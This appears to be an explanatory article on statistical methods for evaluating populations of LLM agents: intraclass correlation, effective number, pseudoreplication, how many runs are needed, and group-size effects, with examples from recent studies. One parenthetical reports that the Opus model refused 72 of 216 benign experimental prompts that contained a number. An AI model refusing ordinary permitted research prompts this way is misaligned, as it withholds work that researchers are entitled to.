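The numbers made no difference to Haiku, and the small change in Luna was not statistically significant. (Ezaki and colleagues left out Opus, which had earlier refused 72 of 216 prompts that contained a number.) But when Haiku agents were told to choose B if their number was below 0.22 and A otherwise, they all complied, and the groups completed 7.46 jobs on average. So different inputs spread agents out only if the model's choice depends on those inputs, and an evaluator has to check this for each model.

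Acting alike does not always harm a group's results. Haiku agents still all chose A when only six jobs remained, or when they had a second round to resend rejected jobs, and in both cases the groups completed every job.

### Correlation and the effective number

The difference between the groupings can be put in a formula. Let Y be 1 if an agent chooses A and 0 if it does not, and suppose that each of N agents chooses A with probability p. A single choice then has variance p(1 − p). Suppose also that any two agents in the same run have correlation r, so that their covariance is r·p(1 − p). The variance of the group's average is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

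Var(average) = [N·p(1 − p) + N(N − 1)·r·p(1 − p)] / N²

= p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)r] / N

For independent agents the variance is just p(1 − p)/N. The *effective number* is the number of independent agents whose average would vary as much as that of the N correlated ones:

effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for yes/no votes from repeated runs of a model. Survey statisticians have long used it for samples in which people from the same household or village answer alike. It also matters for statistical tests on groups of agents, covered in a later section.

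With N = 100 agents and r = 0.1, the effective number is 100/(1 + 9.9), or about 9. With 1,000 agents, it rises only to about 9.9. It can never exceed 1/r, which is 10 here, because each new agent mostly repeats what the others have contributed.

If p is one half, the share of 100 independent agents choosing A falls between roughly 40% and 60% in 95% of runs. With r = 0.1, that range widens to roughly 18% to 82%. A run in which 75% choose A is then fairly ordinary, but an evaluator who assumed independence would consider it nearly impossible.

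A modest shared influence can produce a correlation of 0.1 between agents' choices. Suppose some shared input raises every agent's probability of choosing A to 66% in half of the runs and lowers it to 34% in the other half. Within each run, the agents choose independently. The correlation is the variance of these run-level probabilities divided by p(1 − p), where p = 0.5 is the overall probability of choosing A. This gives 0.16²/0.25, or about 0.1. This *intraclass correlation* measures how much more alike agents in the same run are than agents from different runs.

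For Sol, the group counts imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.84 when the agents shared a number and about 0.02 when their numbers were distinct. By the formula, nine agents that shared a number varied as much as 1.2 independent agents would.

Once the prompt was fixed, the instances behaved much like independent draws. Ezaki and colleagues took 72 conditions in which every agent had the same prompt. In each, they estimated the choice probabilities from 11 of the 12 groups and used them to predict how many jobs the twelfth would complete if its agents chose independently. In the 34 conditions where choices varied, average completions differed from the predictions by a mean of only 0.056 jobs, though this checks the averages and not the whole distribution of group results. The correlation in the common-number version therefore came from an input that varied between groups but not within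 them.

A group can therefore also fail to spread out when r is near zero. If every group had received the number 0.3, almost every Sol agent would probably have chosen A, leaving hardly any variation for a correlation to measure. The groups would still have lost two jobs each, because each agent was individually too likely to choose A.

The ideal split requires a negative r. If exactly seven of nine agents choose A in every run and chance decides which seven, the average never varies, so 1 + 8r must equal zero and r is −1/8. If one agent chooses B, any other agent is slightly more likely to have chosen A. Separate copies with no shared plan and no information about each other have no obvious way to produce this pattern.

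### Missing a target together

A group can miss its target because its agents are correlated or because they all lean the same way. An experiment with a stated target makes it possible to measure the two separately. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, gave groups of four agents a common goal: to keep the fraction f that participates in an activity close to a target q of one third. The penalty was (f − q)², whose expected value is

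variance of f + (average f − q)²

If four agents each participate independently with probability 1/3, the expected penalty is 1/18, or about 0.056. If all four always made the same choice but still participated a third of the time on average, it would be 0.222. If none of them ever participated, it would be 0.111.

The prompts differed in a single line, which in most versions held an identifier for the agent, such as a long string of random digits. When each agent had a different random identifier, groups of GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash came close to the figure expected from independent choices. When the whole group shared one identifier, the average participation rate stayed about the same, but 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's were unanimous, compared with the 19% and 22% expected from independent choices at the same participation rates. The penalty rose to 0.21 and 0.19, worse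 than if nobody had participated.

Both models mostly behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and participated when it fell in the lowest third of its range. When Ezaki and colleagues removed the identifier, 39% of Sol's groups were unanimous, close to the 33% expected from independent choices, so identical prompts were not enough to cause the problem.

Giving each agent its own identifier did not always help either. A widely used type of identifier begins with its creation time, so identifiers made in the same millisecond differ only in their later digits. When read as numbers, they all fell far below one third of the range. Participation rose to 95% with Sol and 93% with Gemini, and the penalty rose to 0.385 and 0.368, respectively. Most of this loss came from the average being wrong, so a test of average rates alone would detect the problem. The same test would not detect the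 problem with a shared identifier, where most of the loss came from correlation.

Telling the agents to choose at random and independently of the others reduced the correlation but did not remove it. With a shared identifier, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous, compared with the 18% and 40% expected if the agents' choices were independent.

Luna's results suggest that the effect depends on the task and settings as well as the model. In the participation task, Luna always participated when its private random number was below one third and never otherwise. In the server task, the number barely affected its choice. But the participation task stated a target and used high reasoning effort, while the server task had no target and used no reasoning, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

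### What goes into an estimate of effective size

The formula is easy to apply once r is known, but different ways of estimating r can give very different answers. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) estimated the effective size of teams of up to 30 agents that answered exam questions. The effect is named after Maximilien Ringelmann, whose rope-pulling experiments, published in 1913, found that output per person fell as teams grew.

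Most of the results come from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. Agents answered each question alone and then revised their answers twice. In the debate version, they saw the other agents' answers. In a second version, they saw only their own earlier answer, presented as a teammate's, so this version is a kind of solo control. In a third version, they saw answers to unrelated questions.

Their main measure of effective size is 2 to the power of H, where H is the entropy of the team's answers in bits. A team that agrees completely scores 1, and a team of 30 with 30 different answers scores 30. If 27 agents give one answer and three give another, the score is about 1.4. For teams of 30, the averages were:

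| Questions | Debate | Own earlier answer | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard (multiple choice) | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.37 |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.76 |
| GSM-Hard (arithmetic, free answer) | 1.79 | 6.10 | 6.44 |

When agents read one another's answers to the arithmetic problems, most of the variety disappeared. The multiple-choice questions produced little variety to begin with. Even agents that had never communicated agreed so much on MMLU-Hard that the estimated ceiling for a team of any size was about 1.1.

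Bertalanič and Fortuna also model how redundancy changes with team size, using r = c × N^(−β). When β is zero, the correlation stays at c as agents join, and the effective number cannot exceed 1/c. When β is between zero and one, the effective number keeps growing, but more slowly than the team. On the arithmetic problems, β was about 0.01 for debate and 0.25 for agents that saw only their own answers. Curves fitted to teams of two, three and five predicted the efficiency of teams of seven to 30 with an average error of 5.5%.

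But a low effective size in this study does not mean that agents copied one another. Besides entropy, the study uses a measure of agreement:

ρ = (N·A − 1)/(N − 1)

A is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the team match, where the same agent may be drawn twice. The expression equals the share of pairs of different agents that gave the same answer, and it replaces r in the formula. It is zero only if no two agents ever agree, so it doesn't correct for agreement by chance. Thirty agents guessing independently among four options would agree in a quarter of pairs and count as 3.6 agents. Thirty independent agents that are each right 95% of the time would agree in at least 90% of pairs and count as about 1.1. Bertalanič and Fortuna acknowledge that the formula strictly applies to right-or-wrong scores, and that using it for agreement is a rescaling by definition. The expression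 is a reasonable measure of how little variety a team has, but a poor measure of how much its members influence each other.

Their other estimate uses a true correlation between agents' right-or-wrong scores. For 30 agents on MMLU-Hard, it was 0.92 after debate and 0.87 when agents saw only their own answers. Much of this correlation arises because all the agents tend to get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. Adjusting for difficulty, estimated from the first-round answers, lowered the figures to 0.74 and 0.33. For agents that saw unrelated answers, the adjustment lowered the correlation from 0.79 to 0.04.

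The same problem arises when one model judges many answers repeatedly. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, half of the answers are correct, and its repeated judgments of each answer are otherwise independent. Pooled over all answers, the judgments have a correlation of 0.81, only because the model is accurate. Among the correct answers alone, or the wrong ones alone, the correlation is zero. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore computes the correlation separately for each group. In its data, two models that reason by default seemed to have much higher correlations than the others, but the difference disappeared when the two groups were separated.

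Errors can also be strongly correlated across different models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge how pairs of sentences relate logically. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

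Kohli addressed two of the difficulties above. The correlation of errors is zero for independent judges, so it does not count chance agreement. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar extent, the average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty of this kind explains only a small part of the original correlation. The formula also assumes that all pairs are equally correlated, but the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. A method without that assumption, based on the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations, gave 2.16, so the unevenness made little difference here.

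### What an evaluator has to record

Even a well-estimated r does not determine how often a group outcome occurs. Suppose three agents each choose A half the time, and in every run either none of them or exactly two choose it, with all four possible patterns equally likely. Each pair of agents is uncorrelated, so the effective number is three, the same as for independent agents. But the three never all choose A, while independent agents would do so in one run out of eight.

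The evaluator therefore needs to record each agent's choice and which run it belonged to. A total such as "160 of 216 chose A" cannot be split back into groups. With this record, a simple first check is to compare the share of unanimous groups with p^N + (1 − p)^N, the share expected if the N agents in each group choose independently, each choosing A with probability p.

The record also has to show which inputs the agents shared. In the server task, Ezaki and colleagues computed a hash, a short code derived from the text, of each complete prompt to verify which agents had received identical text. Where prompts differ, it helps to save them in full, because identifiers that look different may share the digits that the model uses. The record should also include shared status reports with their layout, because the layout affected the choices too.

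The date also matters. When Luna was given the same prompt without the record of A's success, the share of runs in which it chose A ranged from 27% to 52% across four rounds of data collection in October 2026. Runs from the same day may therefore resemble one another more than runs from different days, even if their prompts are identical.

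## Why the run is the unit and how many runs are needed

In the naming game, the 40 populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet split 26 to 14 in favour of M, which is weak evidence of a preference. Each population had 24 agents, so 624 of 960 agents finished on M. If these are counted as 960 separate choices, the result is more than nine standard errors from an even split, which chance would practically never produce.

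The experiment produced 40 outcomes, one per run, and counting each agent as a separate outcome would be a mistake. All 24 agents in a settled population use the same letter, so an evaluator who has checked one learns nothing from checking the other 23.

### Pseudoreplication

Ecologists call this mistake *pseudoreplication*. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, defines it as testing for the effect of a treatment when the experimenter applied it only once, or when the repetitions are not independent. In one of the examples, a researcher tests whether leaves rot faster at a depth of one metre than at ten by placing eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significant difference shows only that the two spots differ, and two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much.

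Hurlbert also calculated how often this mistake produces false alarms. Suppose a researcher sprays half of a field with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles, and the two halves happen to have 52 and 50 beetles per square metre. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm 5% of the time. With three samples from each half, the rate is 6%, and with 30 it is 16%. With 300, the same calculation gives about 86%. The extra samples measure the difference between the two halves more precisely, but that difference has nothing to do with the herbicide. If the researcher instead sprays randomly chosen small plots all over the field, the false alarm rate stays at 5% however many plots there are.

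Comparing one run of 1,000 agents under one prompt with one run of 1,000 agents under another can't separate the effect of the prompt from ordinary variation between runs. Two runs with the same prompt would also differ somewhat, and with enough agents a statistical test will detect that difference.

Hurlbert does not object to taking many measurements per unit, which makes each unit's value more precise. The simplest approach is to average them into one number per unit and analyse only those numbers. Schank, in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, argues that concern about pseudoreplication comes from misunderstandings of hypothesis testing, randomisation and statistical independence. For groups of agents, though, an experimenter can measure the amount of dependence.

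### Variance between runs and within runs

Suppose an experimenter makes R runs with N agents each and averages some measurement over all of them. The variance of that average is

s²(between runs)/R + s²(within runs)/(R × N)

The between-run variance describes how much the underlying level differs from one run to the next. The within-run variance describes how much individual agents scatter around the level of their own run. Adding agents to each run shrinks only the second term. (The effective-number formula in the previous section expresses the same result for a single run.)

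The earlier example of a shared input, which set every agent's probability of choosing A at either 66% or 34% for a whole run, shows how much this matters. The between-run variance there is 0.16² = 0.0256, and the within-run variance is 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244. The standard error of the estimated share choosing A depends on the design as follows:

| Runs | Agents per run | Total choices | Standard error (percentage points) |
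|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.2 |

Using ten times as many agents per run reduces the standard error by 0.2 points, while doubling the number of runs reduces it by 1.6. Treating the 1,000 choices in the top row as independent would give a standard error of 1.6 instead of 5.3.

Groups of ten may not behave like groups of 100, so an experimenter interested in populations of 100 has to use runs of 100, even though the smaller groups in the bottom row look more efficient.

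Estimating the variance between runs requires more than one run. *Topology-Aware LLM-Driven Social Simulation* (2026) describes a run in which 50 agents exchanged opinions. Nine groups of agents with similar opinion paths covered about 80% of the agents, so the run probably contained far fewer than 50 distinct opinion paths. Some of this similarity might come from a tendency of the model that would appear in every run, and some might come from events in this particular run, but only more runs could separate the two.

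### Identical copies, with and without conversation

Agents in a naming game earn points for agreeing, so we would expect them to depend on one another. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) examines whether conversation also changes agents' answers to questions unrelated to its topic.

In each run of their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues had eight identical copies of the open model Qwen3-122B act as a committee that divides a budget. The money was for community grants in one scenario and for preparing a firm and its staff for AI in the other. Four agents received a briefing that favoured some uses of the money, and the other four received one that favoured different uses. The agents then talked in pairs for 30 rounds, always within their own group of four. Before and after, each agent answered a ten-question personality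 test that gives five scores between 1 and 5. To get one "drift" figure per run, Zheng and colleagues added up the absolute changes in each agent's five scores and averaged the totals over the eight agents.

They compared these runs with runs in which agents received the briefing but had no conversation. They also ran a solo control, in which each agent made as many model calls as an agent in conversation but wrote private reasoning about the budget and saw no other agent's text.

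| Condition | Runs per scenario | Drift, grants | Drift, firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing only | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Briefing and solo writing | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Briefing and conversation | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Drift was higher in the runs with conversation than in the briefing-only runs, by 0.92 in the grants scenario and 0.91 in the firm scenario, or about 0.18 points on each of the five scores. Zheng and colleagues tested the difference using the 13 run averages rather than the 104 agents. They compared it with the differences produced by all 1,287 ways of labelling five of the 13 runs "briefing only". In the grants scenario, all eight conversation runs drifted more than all five briefing-only runs, so only the true labelling gives a difference this large, and the p-value is 1/1,287, or 0.0008. In the firm scenario, five labellings give a difference at least as large as the observed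 one, so the p-value is 5/1,287, or 0.0039.

The solo control weakens the conclusion in the paper's title. Solo writing raised drift by 0.69 and 0.71, about three-quarters of the effect. The remaining differences of 0.23 and 0.20 have p-values of 0.14 and 0.39. The experiment therefore shows that 30 rounds of activity change how these agents answer a personality test, but not that the presence of other agents does. The solo runs also matched the conversation runs in number of calls but not in length of text, because Zheng and colleagues had not saved the token counts for the conversation runs.

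Drift is also not the same as dependence. Eight agents could all drift a long way, each in its own direction, and remain eight independent observations. The relevant measure is the intraclass correlation, which Zheng and colleagues estimated for two of the conditions:

| Condition | Grants | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing only | 0.129 | 0.043 |
| Briefing and conversation | −0.079 | 0.034 |

With a correlation of 0.129, eight agents carry about as much information as 4.2 independent ones. The agents in the runs that gave this value never met, so conversation cannot explain it, and it may well be due to chance. With five runs of eight agents, such an estimate has a standard error of roughly 0.09 when the true correlation is zero, and none of the four values is clearly different from zero. The values do not show that the agents were independent either. For the conversations about the firm,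 the data are also compatible with a true correlation of 0.2, at which eight agents would carry little more information than three independent ones.

Agents in the same run can also be more correlated on one outcome than on another, so an evaluator who found no correlation on the personality test could not assume that there was none on the budget. When agents described their views on the budget in their own words, members of the same group came to use more similar wording than members of different groups. In the grants scenario, this gap in word overlap grew from 0.059 to 0.087 between rounds 5 and 30 of the conversations, but stayed at about 0.025 for the solo agents.

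Using runs as the unit avoids having to settle this for every outcome. If the agents really are independent, the run averages will differ little from one another, and a test on those averages will be nearly as sensitive as one on the agents, as long as there are enough runs. With few runs, the loss can be large. Zheng and colleagues report both kinds of analysis for the same data:

| Comparison | Difference in drift | p-value, by agent | p-value, by run |
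|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and briefing against briefing only, grants | +0.92 | below 0.0000001 | 0.0008 |
| Conversation and briefing against neither, firm | +0.65 | 0.002 | 0.055 |
| Briefing only against neither, grants | −0.43 | 0.014 | 0.125 |

Two of the three results are no longer significant at the usual 5% threshold. In both, the condition with neither briefing nor conversation had only three runs.

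### The smallest p-value that a few runs can give

With three runs in each of two conditions, there are only 20 ways to assign the condition labels to the runs. The most extreme result is that all three runs in one condition score higher than all three in the other. Swapping the labels gives an equally large difference in the opposite direction, so the smallest p-value a two-sided permutation test can give is 2/20, or 0.10, however large the effect.

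Zheng and colleagues ran into this limit when they repeated part of the experiment without the module that summarised each agent's memories. Conversation and briefing again produced more drift than neither, by 1.71 and 0.96 points respectively, but both p-values were exactly 0.10, so they called this check exploratory. They also ran five other models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three times per condition, which was too few runs to test any of those models separately at the 5% level. Averaged over the two scenarios, all five showed more drift with conversation than with the briefing alone. If each model were equally likely to go either way, the chance of that would be 1/32, or about 3%.

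Four runs per condition bring the smallest possible p-value down to 2/70, or 0.029, and five bring it down to 2/252, or 0.008. A t-test can give smaller values with three runs, but it assumes that run outcomes follow a bell curve. That is a poor assumption for populations that tend to end up entirely on one side or the other, and three runs are too few to check it.

### Planning the number of runs

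These are bare minimums. The number of runs needed to detect a tendency reliably depends on how strong the tendency is.

Suppose a population settles on either Q or M, and the experimenter wants to know whether it favours one of them. The experimenter tests at the 5% level and wants an 80% chance of detecting a preference if M actually wins with probability p. The approximate number of runs is

R = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

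The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call *power*. If M wins 70% of the time, √(0.7 × 0.3) is 0.458, the top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.385 = 1.365, and dividing by 0.2 gives 6.83. The square is 46.6, so the experimenter needs about 47 runs. (With exact binomial probabilities in place of this approximation, it takes 49.)

| True share of runs won by M | Runs needed |
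|---|---|
| 90% | 10 |
| 80% | 20 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |

Halving the distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula because a run that ends in agreement produces one outcome, whether it had 24 agents or 2,400.

By this standard, the 40 runs per model in the naming game were more than enough for Llama 3, whose populations all settled on M, but too few for Claude, whose populations did so in 26 runs. If Claude's true rate is 65%, as that result suggests, 40 runs would detect the preference only about 43% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 85 runs.

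Comparing two conditions takes more runs than comparing one condition with a fixed 50%, because both rates are uncertain. An experimenter needs about 93 runs of each condition, or 186 in total, to distinguish a population that picks M in 70% of runs from one that picks it in 50%. But a handful of runs is enough if the effect is all-or-nothing. In the road experiment of Ezaki and colleagues, all ten runs with the warning froze and none of the ten runs with any other message did. If the message made no difference, the chance that ten frozen runs out of 20 would all fall in the same condition is less than 1 in 90,000.

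For outcomes measured on a scale, the number of runs per condition is about

7.85 × (s₁² + s₂²) / d²

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the run averages in the two conditions and d is the difference to detect. (The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, without rounding.) Zheng and colleagues published the drift of every run, so this formula can show what it would take to settle whether conversation adds anything to solo writing. In the grants scenario, the run averages have standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.27. Detecting a difference of 0.23 would take about 19 runs per condition, where the experiment had eight and five. In the firm scenario, the conversation runs varied more, and a difference of 0.20 would take about 43.

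### How many runs researchers use

Many experiments on groups of agents use far fewer runs than these calculations require. Yang used three to five runs per claim in the consensus experiments, and Fadel and colleagues used three seeds for each combination of model and question. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticises earlier simulations for relying on a single run, which gives no information about uncertainty. That study simulated an online technology forum 30 times with the same settings and a new seed each time.

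Single-agent test scores also vary between identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, note that most researchers run a coding agent once per task. They ran three models in two software frameworks and at two temperature settings, ten times each, on a set of 500 programming tasks. For identical set-ups, the gap between the lowest and highest scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature zero, where Qwen3-32B ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%, because the software that runs the models introduces small differences of its own. The runs diverged early, often within the first few percent of their text. The scores varied this much even though each is an average over 500 tasks, whereas a population that settles on a letter produces only one yes-or-no result per run.

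The most detailed analysis of how many seeds are needed is by Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*. They had ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters play five two-player games against one another, with one round per game and 300 seeds for each pairing. They then drew smaller samples from the 300 and checked how often these gave the same ranking of two models as the full set.

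The answer depended heavily on the game. In Cournot duopoly, where two firms choose how much to produce, 20 seeds were enough to match 95% of the rankings. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide a budget among battlefields, it took 200, because all the models divided the budget almost evenly and so scored nearly the same. (The 200 may be too low, since a sample of 200 out of 300 seeds already contains most of the set it is compared with.)

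Mammadli and colleagues also calculated the smallest gap between two models that their design could detect:

smallest gap = 2.8 × √[(ω² + (σ₁² + σ₂²)/K) / M]

M is the number of opponents that both models face, K is the number of seeds per opponent, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances from seed to seed. ω² measures how much the gap between the two models changes from one opponent to another. This is the same variance split as above, with opponents in place of runs and seeds in place of agents. More seeds shrink the σ terms but do not change ω². In the games where the models differed enough to detect anything, the share of detectable gaps stopped rising at around 150 seeds, so learning more beyond that point requires more opponents.

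Their numbers do not apply directly to larger groups, since two players meeting for one round have no shared history. When they tested software that learns over 300 rounds which model to use, they ran only one seed per matchup to save money. Those 300 rounds form a single history of learning, so the results do not show how much a second run against the same opponent might have differed.

### Runs that share something

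Separate runs are not always independent. Hurlbert describes sets of aquaria in which all the tanks receiving one treatment share a heating or filtration system. If that system fails, it harms every tank with that treatment, and the harm looks like an effect of the treatment.

In experiments with agents, the shared part may be a population, a network of contacts or a seed. Granovetter's crowd is an extreme case. An experimenter who draws one set of thresholds at random and repeats the run 1,000 times will see the same ending 1,000 times, and may conclude that crowds of this kind always riot. A fresh set of thresholds could have produced a crowd that never does. With G networks and K runs on each, the variance of the average outcome is

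s²(between networks)/G + s²(between runs on the same network)/(G × K)

so 50 runs on one network give a good estimate for that network and no information about how others would differ. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) avoids the problem by assigning roles afresh and restarting every agent for each run.

Whether to change the agents' arrangement between runs depends on the claim. A company that wants to know how its own fifty agents will behave in their existing arrangement should keep it fixed, but a researcher making a claim about populations of fifty agents in general has to vary it.

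A repeated run may also contain no new randomness. In the condition with neither briefing nor conversation, Zheng and colleagues sampled the agents' budget divisions at temperature zero. All three runs gave identical answers, so they count as one observation of that outcome.

The model itself can be a confound, like the shared pump. For one of their five other models, Zheng and colleagues made the conversation runs through a service labelled "deepseek-chat" and the briefing-only runs through one labelled "deepseek-v4-flash". They did not record the exact versions, so any difference between those conditions may come partly from a difference between models. Behaviour can also change over time under a single label, as GPT-6 Luna's did between rounds of data collection in the server experiment. Hurlbert's remedy is to intersperse the treatments, which for agents means alternating runs from different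 conditions instead of finishing one condition before starting the next.

Sharing something across runs does no harm, and often helps, when all conditions share it equally. Hurlbert accepts a single filtration system as long as all the tanks in the experiment are connected to it. Ezaki and colleagues used the same ten seeds for all four messages in the road experiment, so differences in the agents' starting conditions could not favour one message over another. The analysis should then compare the conditions seed by seed. The sample size is still ten, and testing a fifth message on the same seeds would not increase it.

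### Parallel worlds

Before AI researchers, social scientists faced the problem of having only one history to study. Nobody can replay a hit song's rise to find out how much of it was luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this by letting each song's popularity develop several separate times.

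Salganik, Dodds and Watts recruited 14,341 people to a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how often earlier visitors in their own "world" had downloaded each song. Each of the two experiments had eight such worlds, and each world started with no downloads and ran separately from the others.

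The worlds produced different hits. The songs that did best among participants who chose on their own rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Songs differed more in popularity, and worlds differed more from each other, when participants could see the download counts. Both differences were larger again in the experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity. The variation between runs is the main finding here. A single world with all 14,341 people would have given a very precise list of hits but would not have shown that the list could have been different.

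Macy, Deri, Ruch and Tong (2019) applied the same method to politics in *Opinion Cascades and the Unpredictability of Partisan Polarization*. Democrats and Republicans gave their opinions on issues that had no established party line, and participants in some worlds could see which party had so far been more favourable. The parties moved apart in these worlds, but on many issues Democrats in one world took the side that Republicans took in another. An observer of only one world could easily have attributed the division to the parties' values.

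AI agents make such experiments much easier, since starting another world takes only computing time. Differences between runs also distinguish two kinds of group tendency. All 40 populations of Llama 3 settled on M, so a new population will very probably do the same. If 20 had settled on M and 20 on Q, each population would have had a strong convention, but nobody could have predicted which one.

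### Moltbook

The largest populations of AI agents studied so far come from a setting with only one run. Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit and intended only for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) analysed an archive of roughly its first three weeks, with 90,704 active agents and more than 2.7 million interactions.

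The variance between runs cannot be estimated from one run, so even a very narrow interval from a single run leaves it out. The Moltbook study traced how phrases spread from agent to agent and fitted a curve to the sizes of the resulting cascades, with an exponent of 2.57 and a 95% interval from 2.54 to 2.60. In a separate model of how soon agents adopt a phrase, each additional exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption, again with a very narrow interval. These intervals describe how precisely the data determine the numbers for this one history. If someone had started Moltbook again with other early users and other early posts, the exponent might have been 2.5 or 3.5.

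The results also depend on the choice of statistical model, and the narrow intervals don't reflect this. In another of Yee and Koh's models, the probability of adopting a phrase rises with the number of exposures, up to about 22. The two models measure somewhat different things, but they lead to different answers about whether repetition helps a phrase to spread, and both estimates have very small error bars.

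Yee and Koh present their figures as reference points for this platform rather than universal constants. They add that voting and posting limits shaped what the agents did, and that the archive doesn't record which model each agent used. As evidence of a collective propensity, the archive is therefore a single run with an unknown mix of models.

A single history can still show that something is possible, and it can support a detailed description of one population. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) compares the activity of about 185,000 Moltbook agents with known patterns from human social media, such as the distribution of activity among users and the shape of discussions. This comparison describes how that population behaved, but it is not evidence of how often another would behave the same way.

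Patterns within one history can also test an explanation of it. In Moltbook's first weeks, news media reported that its agents had developed consciousness, founded religions and declared hostility to humanity. Agents left to themselves post at regular intervals set by a timer in their software, and human prompting disturbs that rhythm. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to conclude that humans had driven most of these stories. This check did not require repeated runs of Moltbook, and repeated runs without it might have been misread in the same way.

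Comparisons within one history are riskier when nobody assigned the groups at random. Yee and Koh found that discussions in which several agents worked on a technical problem scored well below matched threads with a single agent. But as they acknowledge, the problems that attracted several agents and a long discussion may have been harder.

Hurlbert takes a similar view of unreplicated experiments in ecology. Whole lakes and rivers are hard to duplicate, and one treated lake may be worth studying when the expected effect is large or a rough estimate is enough. Hurlbert objects to significance tests that suggest more certainty than one lake can give, but added in a later reply to critics that some kinds of experiment without replicated treatments do allow valid tests. The operator of a site like Moltbook could also create some replication by randomly assigning new agents to several closed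 copies of the site, as Salganik and colleagues did with their listeners. Eight copies with 10,000 agents each would show how much the outcome varies between copies, while one site with 80,000 agents would produce only one outcome.

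## How the result changes with group size

Testing eight copies of a site, each with 10,000 agents, would provide evidence only about groups of 10,000. A larger group can reach a different result even with the same model, prompts and task.

The most detailed evidence comes from a group-size study by Flint and colleagues, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026. They used the two-name game with four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) and eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "man" and "woman". For each model and pair, they ran 1,000 groups of 24 agents, then varied the group size. Quadir, who described the study for City St George's, University of London, says the sizes ranged from two agents to a million.

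Flint and colleagues first recorded each model's choice probabilities for every possible memory in tables. The simulated agents then drew their words from those tables, so no language model answered during the runs. For three combinations of model and word pair, Flint and colleagues also ran groups in which the model itself produced every answer. These results closely matched the simulations, but with 50 such runs per size (20 for Llama), a difference of ten points could easily have gone unnoticed.

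### Amplification, induction and reversal

Groups depart from their members' preferences in three ways. In *amplification*, a group settles on the word its members favour, and does so more reliably than a single instance. For example, fresh instances of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 lean towards "Mexican" over "American", and their groups of 24 lean further the same way. In *induction*, the members have no preference but the group does, as when both models' groups favour "African" over "White". In *reversal*, the group settles on the word its members disfavour. Both models' groups favour "gay", although their fresh instances lean towards "straight".

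The older mathematical naming game, in which each agent has a fixed bias, produces only amplification. Language models can produce the other two because their preference between the words changes with what is in their memory.

At N = 24, Llama's groups settled on the same word almost every time, while GPT-4o's showed only mild preferences. It would be a mistake to conclude that GPT-4o has weak collective preferences in general, as its results for "White" and "African" show:

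| Agents in the group | GPT-4o groups settling on "African" | Majority vote with 60% support |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 64.8% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 73.3% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

The study's preprint gave 62.6% for groups of three, quoted earlier as 63%. The last column, added for comparison, shows the calculated chance that "African" wins a vote among independent voters who each choose it 60% of the time, with a coin toss to break ties.

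### Why chance decides small groups

In a group of three, a few picks can settle the outcome. Once two agents have matched, both tend to repeat the word. The third agent can only meet those two, so it fails to match and soon switches to their word. Either word can win because the first picks are close to 50/50.

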